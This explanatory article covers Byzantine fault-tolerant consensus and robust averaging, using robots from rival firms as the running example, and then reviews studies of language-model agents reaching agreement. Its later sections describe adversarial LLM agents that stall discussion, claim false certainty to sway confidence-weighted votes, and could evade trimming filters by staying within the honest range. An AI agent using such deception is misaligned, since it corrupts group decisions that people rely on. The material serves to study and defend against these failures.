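The other option is to make a weak assumption about timing. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied networks in which either a maximum delay exists but nobody knows it, or a known maximum holds only from some unknown moment onwards, called the global stabilization time. A protocol for the second kind of network has to remain safe however late messages are, and reach a decision after the global stabilization time. The maximum then only has to hold long enough for the robots to finish.

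The table shows the smallest group that can tolerate f faults when the agents themselves run at similar speeds.

| Type of fault | Known maximum delay at all times | Maximum delay unknown, or only eventually reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | No minimum | 2f + 1 |
| Lies, with signatures | No minimum | 3f + 1 |
| Lies, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

Under partial synchrony, signatures no longer reduce the number of agents needed. The two silent robots in the yard may be honest but slow, while two of the five that answered are lying. Checking signatures can't rule this out, so the yard still needs seven robots.

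### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

The best-known protocol built on these ideas is Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), which Castro and Liskov (1999) introduced. It keeps a numbered list of requests that all honest agents carry out in the same order. One agent leads at a time, in a fixed rotation, and each leader's term is called a "view".

Suppose A1 leads, and firm C's office asks the robots to remove charger 2 from tonight's timetable.

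1. **Proposal.** A1 gives the request the next free number, say 12, and sends this assignment to the other six robots. Each checks that the message is authentic, that A1 is the current leader, and that it hasn't already accepted a different request as number 12 in this view.
2. **Prepare.** Each robot that accepts the proposal tells all the others. Once a robot has the proposal and four matching prepare messages from different robots, it knows that a quorum of five has accepted this request as number 12.
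3. **Commit.** The robot then tells all the others that it has this evidence. When it has five matching commit messages, including its own, it carries out the request as soon as it has dealt with requests 1 to 11.

Each robot then replies to firm C's office, which waits for three matching replies. At most two robots are faulty, so at least one of the three replies is from an honest robot.

The proposal takes 6 messages. In the prepare step, six robots send 6 messages each, for a total of 36, and in the commit step seven robots send 6 each, for a total of 42. Excluding the request and the replies, the three steps take 84 messages, or 2n(n − 1) for n robots. That is a tenth of the 840 messages in the last round of the relaying method.

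The commit step is needed in case the leader fails. After the prepare step, a robot knows that a quorum has accepted the request, but the other robots may not. Suppose B1 acted at that point and then lost its radio. If the others had missed some of the prepare messages, none of them would know that a quorum had formed, and the next leader might give number 12 to a different request. With the commit step, B1 acts only when five robots have told it that they have evidence of the quorum, and at least three of these are honest. A new leader has to hear from five robots before it can start. That leaves out only two, so at least one of the three honest robots will pass on the evidence.

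### Replacing a failed leader

Each robot starts a timer when it receives a request it can't yet carry out. If the timer runs out, the robot stops taking part in A1's view and sends all the others a call for a new leader, along with evidence of every request it knows a quorum has accepted. The next robot in the rotation takes over once it has calls from five robots, including itself. It proposes the accepted requests again under their old numbers and fills any gaps with empty requests. The other robots check its proposals by repeating the calculation from the same evidence, so a dishonest new leader can't drop a request that some robot has already carried out without the others noticing.

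The two faulty robots can't remove an honest leader by themselves, because that takes calls from five robots. A robot whose timer is still running joins the call for a new leader only when it has calls from three others, at least one of which must be honest. With a fixed rotation and at most two faulty robots, there can be at most two faulty leaders in a row. Each time a new leader also fails to make progress, the robots double their timeout. If delays stop growing, the timeout eventually becomes long enough for an honest leader to finish.

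PBFT uses timeouts only to make progress. Castro and Liskov contrast it with two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, that relied on timing for correctness. In those systems, an attacker could delay messages to and from honest machines until the others judged them faulty and expelled them. Delaying messages is usually easier than taking control of a machine. Against PBFT, this attack can stop the robots from deciding while it lasts, but it can't make them reach conflicting decisions.

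Castro and Liskov tested PBFT by building a replicated file system. In 1999 it was 3 per cent slower than a standard system without replicas. The software didn't yet include leader replacement, so that figure covers only normal operation. In their later tests with four and seven replicas, the system was between 2 per cent faster and 24 per cent slower than standard ones. Agreement among seven machines on a fast local network is therefore practical, although the extra messages would delay robots with slow radios more.

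PBFT also requires each robot to compute the same result from the same list of requests. If each robot used a language model to draw up the timetable, they could agree on all the requests and still end up with seven different timetables. The leader can instead produce the timetable once and include it in the proposal. But a faulty leader could then send the same bad timetable to everyone, so the robots need a fixed rule for checking it.

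### What a leader can still do

A leader that obeys every rule can still favor some requests over others. Suppose A2 and C1 both ask for the last free slot before the evening deliveries, and C1's request arrives first. As leader, A1 can put A2's request ahead of C1's. All seven robots will agree on that order, A2 will get the slot, and no robot will have proof of wrongdoing. *Proof-Carrying Fair Ordering* (2025) describes the same problem in financial systems, where a leader can make money by reordering or delaying transactions, or inserting its own, without violating safety or liveness.

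Leaving a request out altogether is riskier for A1. If C1 sends its request to all the robots, their timers will start, and they will eventually replace A1. But A1 can hold the request back until just before the timers run out, and by then the slot may be gone.

Frequent leader changes limit how long any one robot can do this. Tendermint, a widely used protocol inspired by PBFT, changes leader every round. HotStuff and its successors also give each block of requests a new leader, and they use fewer messages because robots send their votes to the leader, which bundles them into a certificate for everyone. This exchange takes 12 messages among seven robots, compared with 42 when every robot writes to every other. But *Carry the Tail in Consensus Protocols* (2025) points out that frequent changes make these protocols fragile when leaders are slow, selfish or Byzantine. If honest leaders rarely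 serve consecutively, bad ones can discard their predecessors' blocks and almost halt progress.

According to *Fast Tendermint* (2026), a protocol that tolerates the maximum number of liars needs at least three communication steps to decide, even when all goes well. PBFT meets this minimum with its proposal, prepare and commit steps. Two steps are possible with at least 5f − 1 agents, or nine robots for two liars. The seven robots could decide in two steps if the firms planned for only one liar.

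Another approach is to stop letting the leader choose the order. Each robot reports the order in which it received the requests, and a rule combines the reports. However, even if every robot reports truthfully, there may be no single order that agrees with the majority on every pair of requests. Suppose A2, B1 and C1 each request a slot. Three robots receive the requests in the order A2, B1, C1, two in the order B1, C1, A2, and two in the order C1, A2, B1. Five of the seven then received A2's request before B1's, five received B1's before C1's, and four received C1's before A2's. Any order the group chooses will contradict a majority on at least one pair.

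Protocols for fair ordering can therefore offer only weaker guarantees. *Wendy, the Good Little Fairness Widget* (2020) shows that some natural definitions of a fair order cannot be satisfied if even one participant is corrupt. *SoK* (2024), a survey of protocols for fair message ordering, reports that they require 1.5 to 18 times as much communication as ordinary consensus. A leader that collects the reports can also choose which to use. In tests for *FairDAG* (2025), the Byzantine leaders of two such protocols left out the reports of f honest agents. If a leader in the yard needed only five reports, it could leave out those of two honest robots and include those of both liars, making two of the five false.

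### Doing without a leader

In a leaderless protocol, no single robot's delay can hold up the rest. Having no leader also gives each request a better chance of fair treatment. *Wendy* notes that such protocols tend to be somewhat slower on a well-behaved network, but argues that the loss of speed is worthwhile for trading systems, where fairness matters most.

The number of messages can be much higher. *Prefix Consensus For Censorship Resistant BFT* (2026) presents a leaderless protocol for yes-or-no decisions whose message count grows at most with the cube of the number of agents. The best earlier bound was the fourth power. For seven robots, the cube is 343 and the fourth power is 2,401, but these figures show how the worst case grows and are not message counts. PBFT's message count in normal operation grows with the square, which is 49 for seven robots, and the actual count is 84. The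 firms could exchange a few hundred short messages for a decision they make once an evening, but probably not for every docking request.

A group can also have several leaders at once. Abraham, Alpturer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderless*, consider an attacker that can crash any one agent at a time and switch targets at will. Many protocols never finish under this attack, even on a network with reliable timing, because the attacker can silence each leader in turn. In their protocol, several leaders make proposals, and each agent votes for the whole set it has received by the deadline. After the agents vote, the group reveals a random ranking of the leaders, and each vote counts for the proposal in its set from the highest-ranked leader. The attacker therefore has to choose whom to crash before it knows whose proposal will matter. In tests with random delays and faults, having several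 leaders also reduced the number of failed rounds, even when self-interested leaders held back their proposals to earn more.

If A1, B1 and C1 all made proposals for the yard, firm A could no longer rely on its own ordering of the requests. It might still rank first, so favouritism would be less dependable but still possible.

### Paxos and Raft

Much of this overhead is unnecessary if robots can crash but never send false messages. A quorum then needs to be only a majority, because any two majorities share at least one robot, which will report its vote correctly. A group of 2f + 1 robots can tolerate f crashes, so the seven robots could lose three and continue with four.

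Leslie Lamport's Paxos is the classic protocol of this kind. To settle one question, a robot picks a number higher than any it has seen and asks the others to promise to ignore proposals with lower numbers. Those that promise also report the latest proposal they have accepted, if any. Once a majority has promised, the robot proposes the answer from the highest-numbered proposal in those reports, or its own answer if there are none. The answer becomes final when a majority accepts it. If an earlier answer was already final, at least one robot in the new majority must have accepted it, so the new proposal has to repeat it.

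*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, which produces an equivalent result for a long list of requests and is easier to follow. The robots elect a leader for a numbered term, and each has one vote per term. A robot that receives no message from a leader for a randomly chosen time stands for election. Because the times differ, one robot usually wins before the others stand. The leader adds requests to its list and copies them to the other robots, and a request is final once a majority has it. Robots do not vote for a candidate whose list is less up to date than their own, so a new leader already has every final request. When Ongaro and Ousterhout taught both protocols to 43 students, 33 did better on questions about Raft than on questions about Paxos.

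With a stable leader, a Raft decision among seven robots takes 6 messages out and 6 back, compared with PBFT's 84, but a single robot that lies can break the protocol. Suppose A1 and C1 both stand for leader in the same term, and each needs four votes. A1 has the votes of firm A's three robots, and C1 has its own vote and those of C2 and B2. If B1 votes for both, each has four. The yard then has two leaders that can finalize decisions, and their timetables may conflict.

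There are also leaderless protocols for tolerating crashes. *Making Democracy Work* (2025) corrects and simplifies Egalitarian Paxos, in which any agent can start a decision. Seven robots could tolerate three crashes. They could finish in two message delays if no more than two had crashed and the order of simultaneous requests didn't matter. The original protocol had serious bugs despite years of attention from specialists, so the firms have good reason to use tested software rather than write their own.

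Paxos and Raft are sufficient when one organisation runs all the machines, protects them well, and gives none of them an incentive to cheat. Firm A could use Raft to keep three copies of its fleet planner consistent, and the planner would keep working if one copy were lost. Both protocols are a poor choice for agreement between the three firms, since each firm controls the software on its own robots and may gain by changing it.

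### True, good and fair decisions

None of these protocols can guarantee that the agreed answer is true. If dust on charger 2 makes a broken connector look sound, all seven robots may honestly report "works", and validity then requires them to agree on that wrong answer. Lamport and colleagues note that when a sensor is faulty, agreement can only ensure that every processor uses the same reading. They recommend several separate sensors for any important input.

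A few liars can also change the result of a close vote. Suppose three honest robots report "works", two honest robots report "broken", and both liars say "broken". "Broken" wins by four votes to three, although most honest robots reported "works". Lamport and colleagues find this acceptable because, when loyal generals are almost evenly split between attack and retreat, neither choice could be called bad. That is reasonable for matters of judgment, but whether charger 2 works is a matter of fact.

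Reaching agreement doesn't keep data private either. In PBFT, every robot needs to read the requests to carry them out, so a faulty robot belonging to firm B could pass firm C's delivery schedule to anyone.

Requiring five votes instead of a bare majority doesn't make the outcome fair either. Firms A and B together have exactly five, so they could take every good slot and leave firm C with none. B and C together have only four, so they couldn't pass anything without A.

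## Agreeing on a number by repeated averaging

The robots must agree exactly about charger 2, but for some questions their answers only need to be close to one another. Suppose they have to estimate how many kilowatt-hours the yard will use this evening. Each robot has its own estimate, and some robots are out of radio range of one another. In repeated averaging, every robot sends its estimate to its neighbours, the robots it can reach directly, and then replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its own and theirs. The robots repeat this until their estimates are close enough to one another.

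If x(t) is the list of estimates after t rounds, each round is the multiplication

x(t + 1) = W x(t).

Row i of the matrix W holds the weights that robot i gives to the robots' estimates. The weights are never negative, add up to 1, and are zero for any robot that robot i can't hear.

The same rule works for positions and velocities. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) describes vehicles that meet at one point by averaging their positions, and flocks whose members match their neighbours' velocities. To hold a formation, each vehicle adds a fixed offset, such as "two metres behind A1", before it averages.

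### Where the estimates settle

The estimates converge to a single number if every robot keeps some weight on its own estimate and at least one robot's information can reach all the others, directly or through other robots. On a fixed network, the second condition is also necessary, according to *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013). When links come and go, the estimates still converge if the links that appear within each period of some fixed length together meet the second condition.

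The robots may converge to a number other than the average of their starting estimates. Suppose A1 and C1 are both in range of B1 but not of each other, and each robot gives equal weight to every estimate it has. A1 starts at 18, B1 at 30 and C1 at 21, for an average of 23. After one round they are at 24, 23 and 25.5, and they eventually converge to 24. B1's high estimate counts for more because both of the other robots receive it.

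Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, give the general rule for networks in which information can travel from any agent to any other. The final value is

π₁x₁(0) + π₂x₂(0) + … + πₙxₙ(0),

where the influences π add up to 1 and satisfy π = πW. To find a robot's influence, take the weight that each robot (including itself) gives it, multiply that weight by the influence of the robot giving it, and add up the results. In the example, B1 has an influence of 3/7 and the other two have 2/7 each.

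The limit is the true average if the columns of W also add up to 1, so that every estimate receives the same total weight. Where links work both ways, the robots can achieve this by each moving their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each neighbour's. With a fraction of one-third, A1 rises by 4, C1 rises by 3 and B1 falls by 7. The total stays at 69, so the robots can only agree on 23. The fraction has to be small enough to prevent overshooting, and anything below 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any robot has is safe.

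### How fast they settle

The speed depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of W in absolute value, λ₂. An eigenvalue is the factor by which W multiplies a particular pattern of estimates. The largest is 1 and belongs to the pattern in which all estimates are equal, since averaging leaves them unchanged. The other patterns are forms of disagreement, and λ₂ is the factor for the one that fades most slowly. In the long run, disagreement halves about once every

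ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds. With A1, B1 and C1, λ₂ is 1/2 under equal weights and 2/3 under the fixed fraction. Preserving the true average therefore raises the halving time from 1 round to about 1.7.

The shape of the network usually matters more. If all seven robots are in range of one another and weight every estimate equally, λ₂ is 0 and they agree in one round. If they form a ring in which each has two neighbours, λ₂ is about 0.75 and the halving time is 2.4 rounds. In a ring of seventy, the halving time is about 258 rounds. A few long-distance links can make agreement much faster. Olfati-Saber and colleagues report that randomly rewiring a network of nearest neighbours can raise a closely related measure of speed by several orders of magnitude.

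When Yazici and colleagues tested these formulas on networks of language-model agents, the speed matched the prediction but the final value did not.

### One robot that never moves

Suppose all seven robots are in range of one another and six of them estimate 22, but B2 reports 42 in every round. Each of the six replaces its estimate h with (6h + 42)/7, so its distance from 42 shrinks to 6/7 of its previous value each round. The distance starts at 20 and is about 4.3 after ten rounds, when the six estimates are about 37.7, and they eventually converge to 42. The first round moves them by less than 3, so most of a stubborn robot's influence comes from repetition.

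B2 gives all its weight to itself, so it ends up with all the influence. A sensor stuck on an old reading would have the same effect, so B2 doesn't have to be hostile. Olfati-Saber and colleagues call such an agent a leader, and the firms might want one if a single robot had a reliable meter. But two such robots with different values make full agreement impossible, because neither will change its value.

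### Dropping the extreme reports

The standard way to protect averaging from false reports is to discard extreme values first. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1985) introduced the idea, and researchers now call such methods mean-subsequence-reduced (MSR) filters. If at most f robots may send false reports, each of the other robots sorts the reports, drops the f highest and the f lowest, and averages the rest.

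Suppose five honest robots report 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24, and two liars report 0 and 100. The plain mean is 30. With f = 2, each honest robot drops 0, 20, 24 and 100 and averages the remaining three reports to get 22.

The liars do better if they both report 24. The honest robots then drop 20, 21 and two of the three 24s, and the trimmed mean is 23, which is above the honest mean of 22 but still within the honest range. Reporting 100 twice would also have produced 23, so a more extreme lie doesn't help the liars.

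The filter always keeps the result within the honest range. If a report above that range survived, the f reports dropped from the top would be at least as high, making f + 1 false reports when there are at most f liars. How much this protects the robots depends on how far apart the honest reports are. If they ran from 5 to 60, the liars could do serious damage without leaving the range. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a hostile agent that pushed a group outside its starting range under plain averaging but not under filtering. They note that the agent could still have steered the filtered group to any value inside the range by starting at that value and never changing it.

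One round may not be enough, because Byzantine robots can send different reports to different peers. If the two Byzantine robots send 100 to some honest robots and 0 to others, some will compute 23 and others 21. The spread among the honest robots has fallen from 4 to 2. Dolev and colleagues showed that this spread at least halves in every round if all the robots are in range of one another and there are at least 3f + 1 of them, the same minimum as for exact agreement.

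To guarantee this, the robots average only the lowest surviving report and every f-th one after it. For example, if the honest reports were 20, 20, 24, 24 and 24, averaging all the surviving reports could leave two honest robots 2.67 apart, but this rule would leave them at most 2 apart.

Each robot uses the spread of the reports it receives in the first round to calculate how many rounds it needs. Reducing the spread from 4 to 0.5 takes three rounds, or 126 messages among seven robots. The relaying method for exact agreement uses 840 messages in its last round. By reporting 1,000,000, a liar could extend the averaging to only 21 rounds.

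A deterministic protocol can guarantee approximate agreement without any timing assumptions, although Fischer and colleagues showed that it can't guarantee exact agreement under those conditions. Dolev and colleagues' protocol for this case needs more than five times as many robots as the liars it tolerates, so the yard could tolerate one liar instead of two.

### Which networks are robust enough

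In a larger yard, most robots would be out of range of one another and could filter only what their neighbours sent. LeBlanc and colleagues analyse a version for such networks called W-MSR (weighted MSR). In each round, a robot takes three steps:

1. It sorts its neighbours' reports.
2. It drops the f highest of the reports above its own estimate, or all of them if there are fewer than f, and does the same with the lowest reports below its own.
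3. It takes a weighted average of its own estimate and the reports that remain.

The robot never discards its own estimate, and it needs no map of the network. But the filter can block honest information too.

Suppose firms D and E each bring four robots. Each robot is in range of the other three in its fleet and of its one counterpart in the other fleet. All of firm D's robots estimate 20 and all of firm E's estimate 30. With f = 1, each D robot receives three reports of 20 and one of 30, and drops the 30. Each E robot likewise drops its only report of 20. The estimates therefore stay at 20 and 30, even though every robot reports honestly.

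This network is well connected by the usual measure. Its connectivity, the number of robots that would have to fail to split it, is four. A connectivity of 2f + 1, here three, is enough for methods in which agents know the whole network, provided that a liar has to send the same value to all its neighbours. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) uses this layout to show that local filtering needs a stronger property, called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups with no members in common, at least one robot in them has r or more neighbours outside its own group.

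The two fleets have four links between them, but no robot has more than one link to the other fleet, so the network is only 1-robust. If every robot gains a second link to the other fleet, the network becomes 2-robust. With f = 1, each D robot then drops one report of 30 and keeps the other. Under equal weights, each D robot moves to 22, each E robot moves to 28, and the gap falls from 10 to 6. But with f = 2, each robot drops both reports from the other fleet and neither fleet moves, even though the network's connectivity has risen to five.

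The robustness required depends on what the liars can do. If they can send different values to different peers, filtering works if and only if the network among the honest robots is (f + 1)-robust, whichever robots are lying. A (2f + 1)-robust network always meets this condition. If liars must broadcast the same value to everyone, LeBlanc and colleagues prove that a somewhat weaker condition is enough. For any two groups, either every member of one group must have at least f + 1 neighbours outside it, or at least f + 1 robots across the two groups must each have at least f + 1 neighbours outside their own group. One such robot isn't enough, because it might be a liar.

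In *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (2012), Vaidya, Tseng and Liang proved an equivalent condition for liars that send different values to different peers. It requires more than 3f robots, each hearing from at least 2f + 1 others, but meeting these two requirements is not sufficient. In their counterexample, seven agents form a circle and each hears all the others except the next one. In the yard, the order could be A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, C1, C2. Each robot would hear from five others, as f = 2 requires, and 35 of the 42 one-way links would work.

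Suppose A1 and A3 start at 20, and A2, B1 and B2 start at 24. C1 and C2 are liars that send 0 to A1 and A3 but 100 to A2, B1 and B2. A1 receives 0, 0, 20, 24 and 24, and its filter keeps only the 20. B1 receives 20, 20, 24, 100 and 100, and its filter keeps only the 24. The other three honest robots also keep their starting values, so the five never agree.

Vaidya and colleagues conjecture that a group of seven robots needs at least 20 of its 21 possible two-way links to tolerate two liars. Larger groups can do without a greater share of their links. Twenty robots can tolerate two liars with 85 of their 190 possible links if five of the robots are in range of everyone.

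Checking whether an existing network is robust can take a very long time. For seven robots there are 966 pairs of groups to examine, and for forty there are about 6 × 10¹⁸. Zhang and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Building a robust network is easier. LeBlanc and colleagues show that a network stays r-robust if each new member can hear at least r existing ones, so the firms could start with a small group in which everyone is in range and add members this way.

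Zhang and colleagues also found that large random networks typically become r-robust at about the same density of links at which they become r-connected. This is reassuring for networks without much structure, but robots from one firm probably have many links to one another and few to other firms, which is the kind of layout that fails.

*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) describes the stronger network condition as a trade-off for an algorithm that needs little computation. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, reduce the number of links needed by letting agents relay values over several hops. The links also don't have to work all the time. In a simulation by LeBlanc and colleagues, fourteen agents, one of them hostile, still converged, though more slowly, when about half the links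 failed in nine rounds out of ten.

### Choosing f

The firms won't know how many robots are lying, so they have to set f to the largest number they want to tolerate. Setting it too low can badly distort the average. If two liars report 100 and f is 1, each honest robot drops 20 and one of the 100s. The remaining reports are 21, 22, 23, 24 and 100, and their mean is 38.

Setting f too high has drawbacks even if every robot is honest. If the seven robots honestly report 20, 20, 20, 21, 22, 28 and 30, the mean is 23, but the trimmed mean with f = 2 is 21, because the filter discards the 28 and 30 from the two robots that expect a heavy evening. A high f also slows agreement. Under Dolev and colleagues' guarantee for seven robots, the spread shrinks at least fivefold per round with f = 1 but only twofold with f = 2. In a sparse network, a high f can prevent agreement altogether, as it did with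 firms D and E.

Anand and Pappas found that filtered language-model agents still agreed in every trial when f was 6 and the true number of liars was 0, 2 or 4. But all the agents could hear one another, and the test counted any shared number as a success, so it didn't measure how far filtering moved the result from the honest agents' average.

A sensible way to choose f is to count the robots that could fail together. One bad software update could affect both of firm B's robots or both of firm C's, so f should be at least 2. Seven robots can't tolerate more than two faulty ones, so an update that affects all three of firm A's remains a risk, as it does for exact agreement. For large networks where some robots have many more neighbours than others, LeBlanc and colleagues suggest dropping a fixed fraction of the reports from each end. At 20 per cent, a robot with five neighbours would drop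 one report from each end and a robot with twenty would drop four.

It also helps to compare the results for several values of f. When the liars report 0 and 100, the mean is 30 for f = 0 and 22 for both f = 1 and f = 2. If the results vary a lot, the firms should look at the extreme reports before relying on any result, since an unusual report may be honest.

For networks too sparse for any useful f, *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) proposes Friedkin–Johnsen averaging, in which every agent keeps giving some weight to its own starting value. If the six honest robots that started at 22 give that value half their weight and divide the other half equally among all seven current estimates, B2's constant report of 42 raises their estimates only to 24.5. In the paper's tests on a network where each agent had three neighbours and two agents were hostile,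 this method outperformed W-MSR. However, honest robots with different starting estimates never fully agree, so the firms would have to decide in advance how large a difference they could accept.

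## How reliably language-model agents agree on their own

The protocols and filters described so far require every honest robot to apply the same fixed rule. If a language model controlled each robot, the firms could instead tell the robots to talk until they agreed. In experiments with this approach, some groups usually fail and others almost always succeed.

### Agreeing on a number by discussion

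Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in a group a random number from 0 to 50 and told the group to settle on one of these numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent sent the others a proposed number with a short justification, read the others' proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without a decision. A run counted as "valid consensus" only if all honest agents held the same number and an honest agent had started with it.

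Without adversaries, 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended in valid consensus. The language model Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. Groups of four succeeded 46.6 per cent of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3 per cent. Agents running a few lines of code would have succeeded every time by waiting until they had all the starting numbers and then adopting the lowest.

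Berdoz and colleagues also warned some groups that Byzantine agents might be present, although none were. With Qwen3-14B, the warning lowered the success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent and roughly doubled the time groups took to converge.

They then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones and ran each configuration 25 times. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the success rate. Most failures were timeouts, and groups rarely stopped on an invalid result, so they lost liveness but mostly kept safety. This may be partly because the Byzantine agents were told that they would win if the deadline passed without agreement. An adversary that wanted a particular number might have corrupted more results. The samples are also small, so when the observed success rate is near 50 per cent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 32 to 68 per cent.

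Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest copies of an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. With two Byzantine agents, the honest ones agreed in 10 per cent of trials. When code removed the two highest and two lowest proposals before each model read the rest, they agreed in 100 per cent. Each figure comes from only ten trials, and in other batches with two Byzantine agents the unfiltered rate ranged from 0 to 80 per cent. The filtered rate was at least 90 per cent in all the ten-trial batches, so the filter clearly helped, but the rise from 10 to 100 per cent overstates its usual benefit.

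The adversary was also weak, because it pushed proposals towards 0 or 50, the extreme values that trimming removes. The filter kept working even with more Byzantine agents than the theory allows, which Anand and Pappas attribute to the adversary's weakness. They note that an adversary that proposed numbers within the honest agents' range could get past the filter.

Their standard for "valid consensus" is also weaker than Berdoz and colleagues', so the 100 per cent and the 41.6 per cent measure different things. Their game runs for a fixed number of rounds, so the agents never have to recognise that they have agreed, and any shared number counts, even one that no honest agent started with.

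### Deciding whose answer to trust

Trimming works for numbers because agents can sort them and discard the highest and lowest. Solutions to a maths problem have no such order, so agents need another way to decide which to discard.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of confidence-weighted voting called CP-WBFT. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence from 0 to 1. The confidence comes either from asking the model or from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

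Zheng and colleagues report that groups of seven can reach correct answers even when six members are Byzantine, far beyond the classical limit of two. But the six were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering as well as they could beside one stronger model, not agents that lied. In a maths test in which all the agents could communicate, 70 per cent of the individual answers were right before the agents compared them. Even if the stronger model got every question right, at least 65 per cent of the supposedly Byzantine answers must have been correct. Zheng and colleagues also chose the ten questions for each task to separate strong models from weak ones. The experiment shows that one well-informed agent can lead six weaker ones to the right answer, which is useful but has little to do with tolerating Byzantine agents.

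A liar can mislead the other agents just by claiming certainty. Suppose six honest agents answer 35 with confidence 0.9, and a liar answers 40 with confidence 1. Each honest agent has a neighbour more confident than itself, so all six switch to 40.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, remove this weakness by having the receiver do the scoring. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats four steps:

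1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores each answer it receives, ignoring any confidence the sender claims.
3. Among the answers that scored below its own, it drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours it has to tolerate.
4. It rereads the question with the remaining answers and their scores, then revises its own answer or keeps it.

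This is the W-MSR filter with quality scores in place of numerical values, except that it trims only the low end. The network should be (F + 1)-robust, so that filtering doesn't cut it into isolated groups. With n agents and T rounds, the method takes n(1 + 2T) calls to a language model, or 91 for seven agents and six rounds.

Lee and colleagues tested both methods against adversaries that gave a weak model's answers and claimed a confidence of 1. The table shows how often the stronger honest agents were right in fully connected groups of seven.

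| Task and stronger model | Before discussion | After CP-WBFT | After SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems, GPT-4o mini, one adversary | 81% | 50% | 78% |
| Competition maths, GPT-5.6 Sol, three adversaries | 100% | 10% | 93% |

SAC prevented the collapse, but in these two tests the stronger agents would have done slightly better by ignoring the other agents. In the competition test, four of the seven agents started with the right answer to every problem, so a single majority vote would have been correct every time. SAC was more useful in a group of small open-weight models, where it raised the weaker agents' accuracy on 500 maths problems from 42 to 55 per cent and the stronger agents' from 68 to 72 per cent.

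CP-WBFT works only if every agent reports its confidence honestly. SAC tolerates dishonest agents, but it depends on the honest ones to recognise a good answer. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong. They also tested only one kind of adversary, which replayed poor answers rather than designing persuasive wrong ones. SAC also doesn't guarantee that the honest agents finish with the same answer. It suits problems whose solutions an agent can check by reasoning, but A1 can't learn whether charger 2 works by rereading the other robots' messages.

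### Agreeing without negotiation

Copies of the same model can sometimes agree without discussion, because each can choose on the assumption that the others reason as it does. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, tested this with two to six simulated robots on a grid, each of which had to reach a different goal. The robots had all the distances, ranked the goals and exchanged their rankings once. When several chose the same goal, each separately named the robot that should have it, taking into account that the others ran on the same model.

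In one of the paper's examples, R1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while R2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. If R1 takes G and R2 takes H, the pair needs 8 steps to finish. If they swap goals, the pair needs only 5, so both robots should name R2 for G.

Across 8,511 conflicts, first-attempt agreement ranged from 60.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 99.0 per cent for Gemma 4 12B, and five of the seven models exceeded 90 per cent. Chance alone would produce much of the lowest figure, because 82 per cent of the conflicts involved only two robots, and two robots that choose between two names at random agree half the time. Robots that disagreed tried once more with the names in reverse order. If they disagreed again, the simulation chose a winner at random.

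Sinishaw and colleagues compared this procedure with a rule that always gives the goal to the robot with the lowest number. Every model finished sooner on average, by 0.28 to 2.76 steps, but the rule is easy to beat because it ignores distance. Since every robot knew every distance, each could have run the same program to find the best overall assignment. With six robots, there are only 720 assignments to check. The best assignments averaged 13.17 steps, compared with 13.74 for the best model. If the program had a fixed rule for ties, all the robots would also have computed the same assignment.

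Reasoning alike is a disadvantage when agents have to choose differently. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had each of thirteen models play one-round games with copies of itself, without communication. A score of 1 meant the best joint result, and 0 meant the worst result possible in a symmetric equilibrium, in which both players follow the same strategy and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1 in five of seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. In games that rewarded different choices, however, several smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to make the same choice. Similarly, two robots that each pick "the nearest free charger" could collide if their reasoning leads them to the same one.

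The team games, with four to six agents and three possible actions, were harder still, and nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. Gemini and GPT were left out of the team games because of the cost, so it is unknown whether these stronger models would have failed too.

### Agents built on different models

People who must match without communicating often choose an option that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. If two people are trying to name the same number from 1 to 100, for example, both might choose 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models and points out that agents built on different models may fail to match, even if each is competent, because different options stand out to them. Robots from rival firms would probably run on different models, and then an agent can't predict the others from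 its own reasoning.

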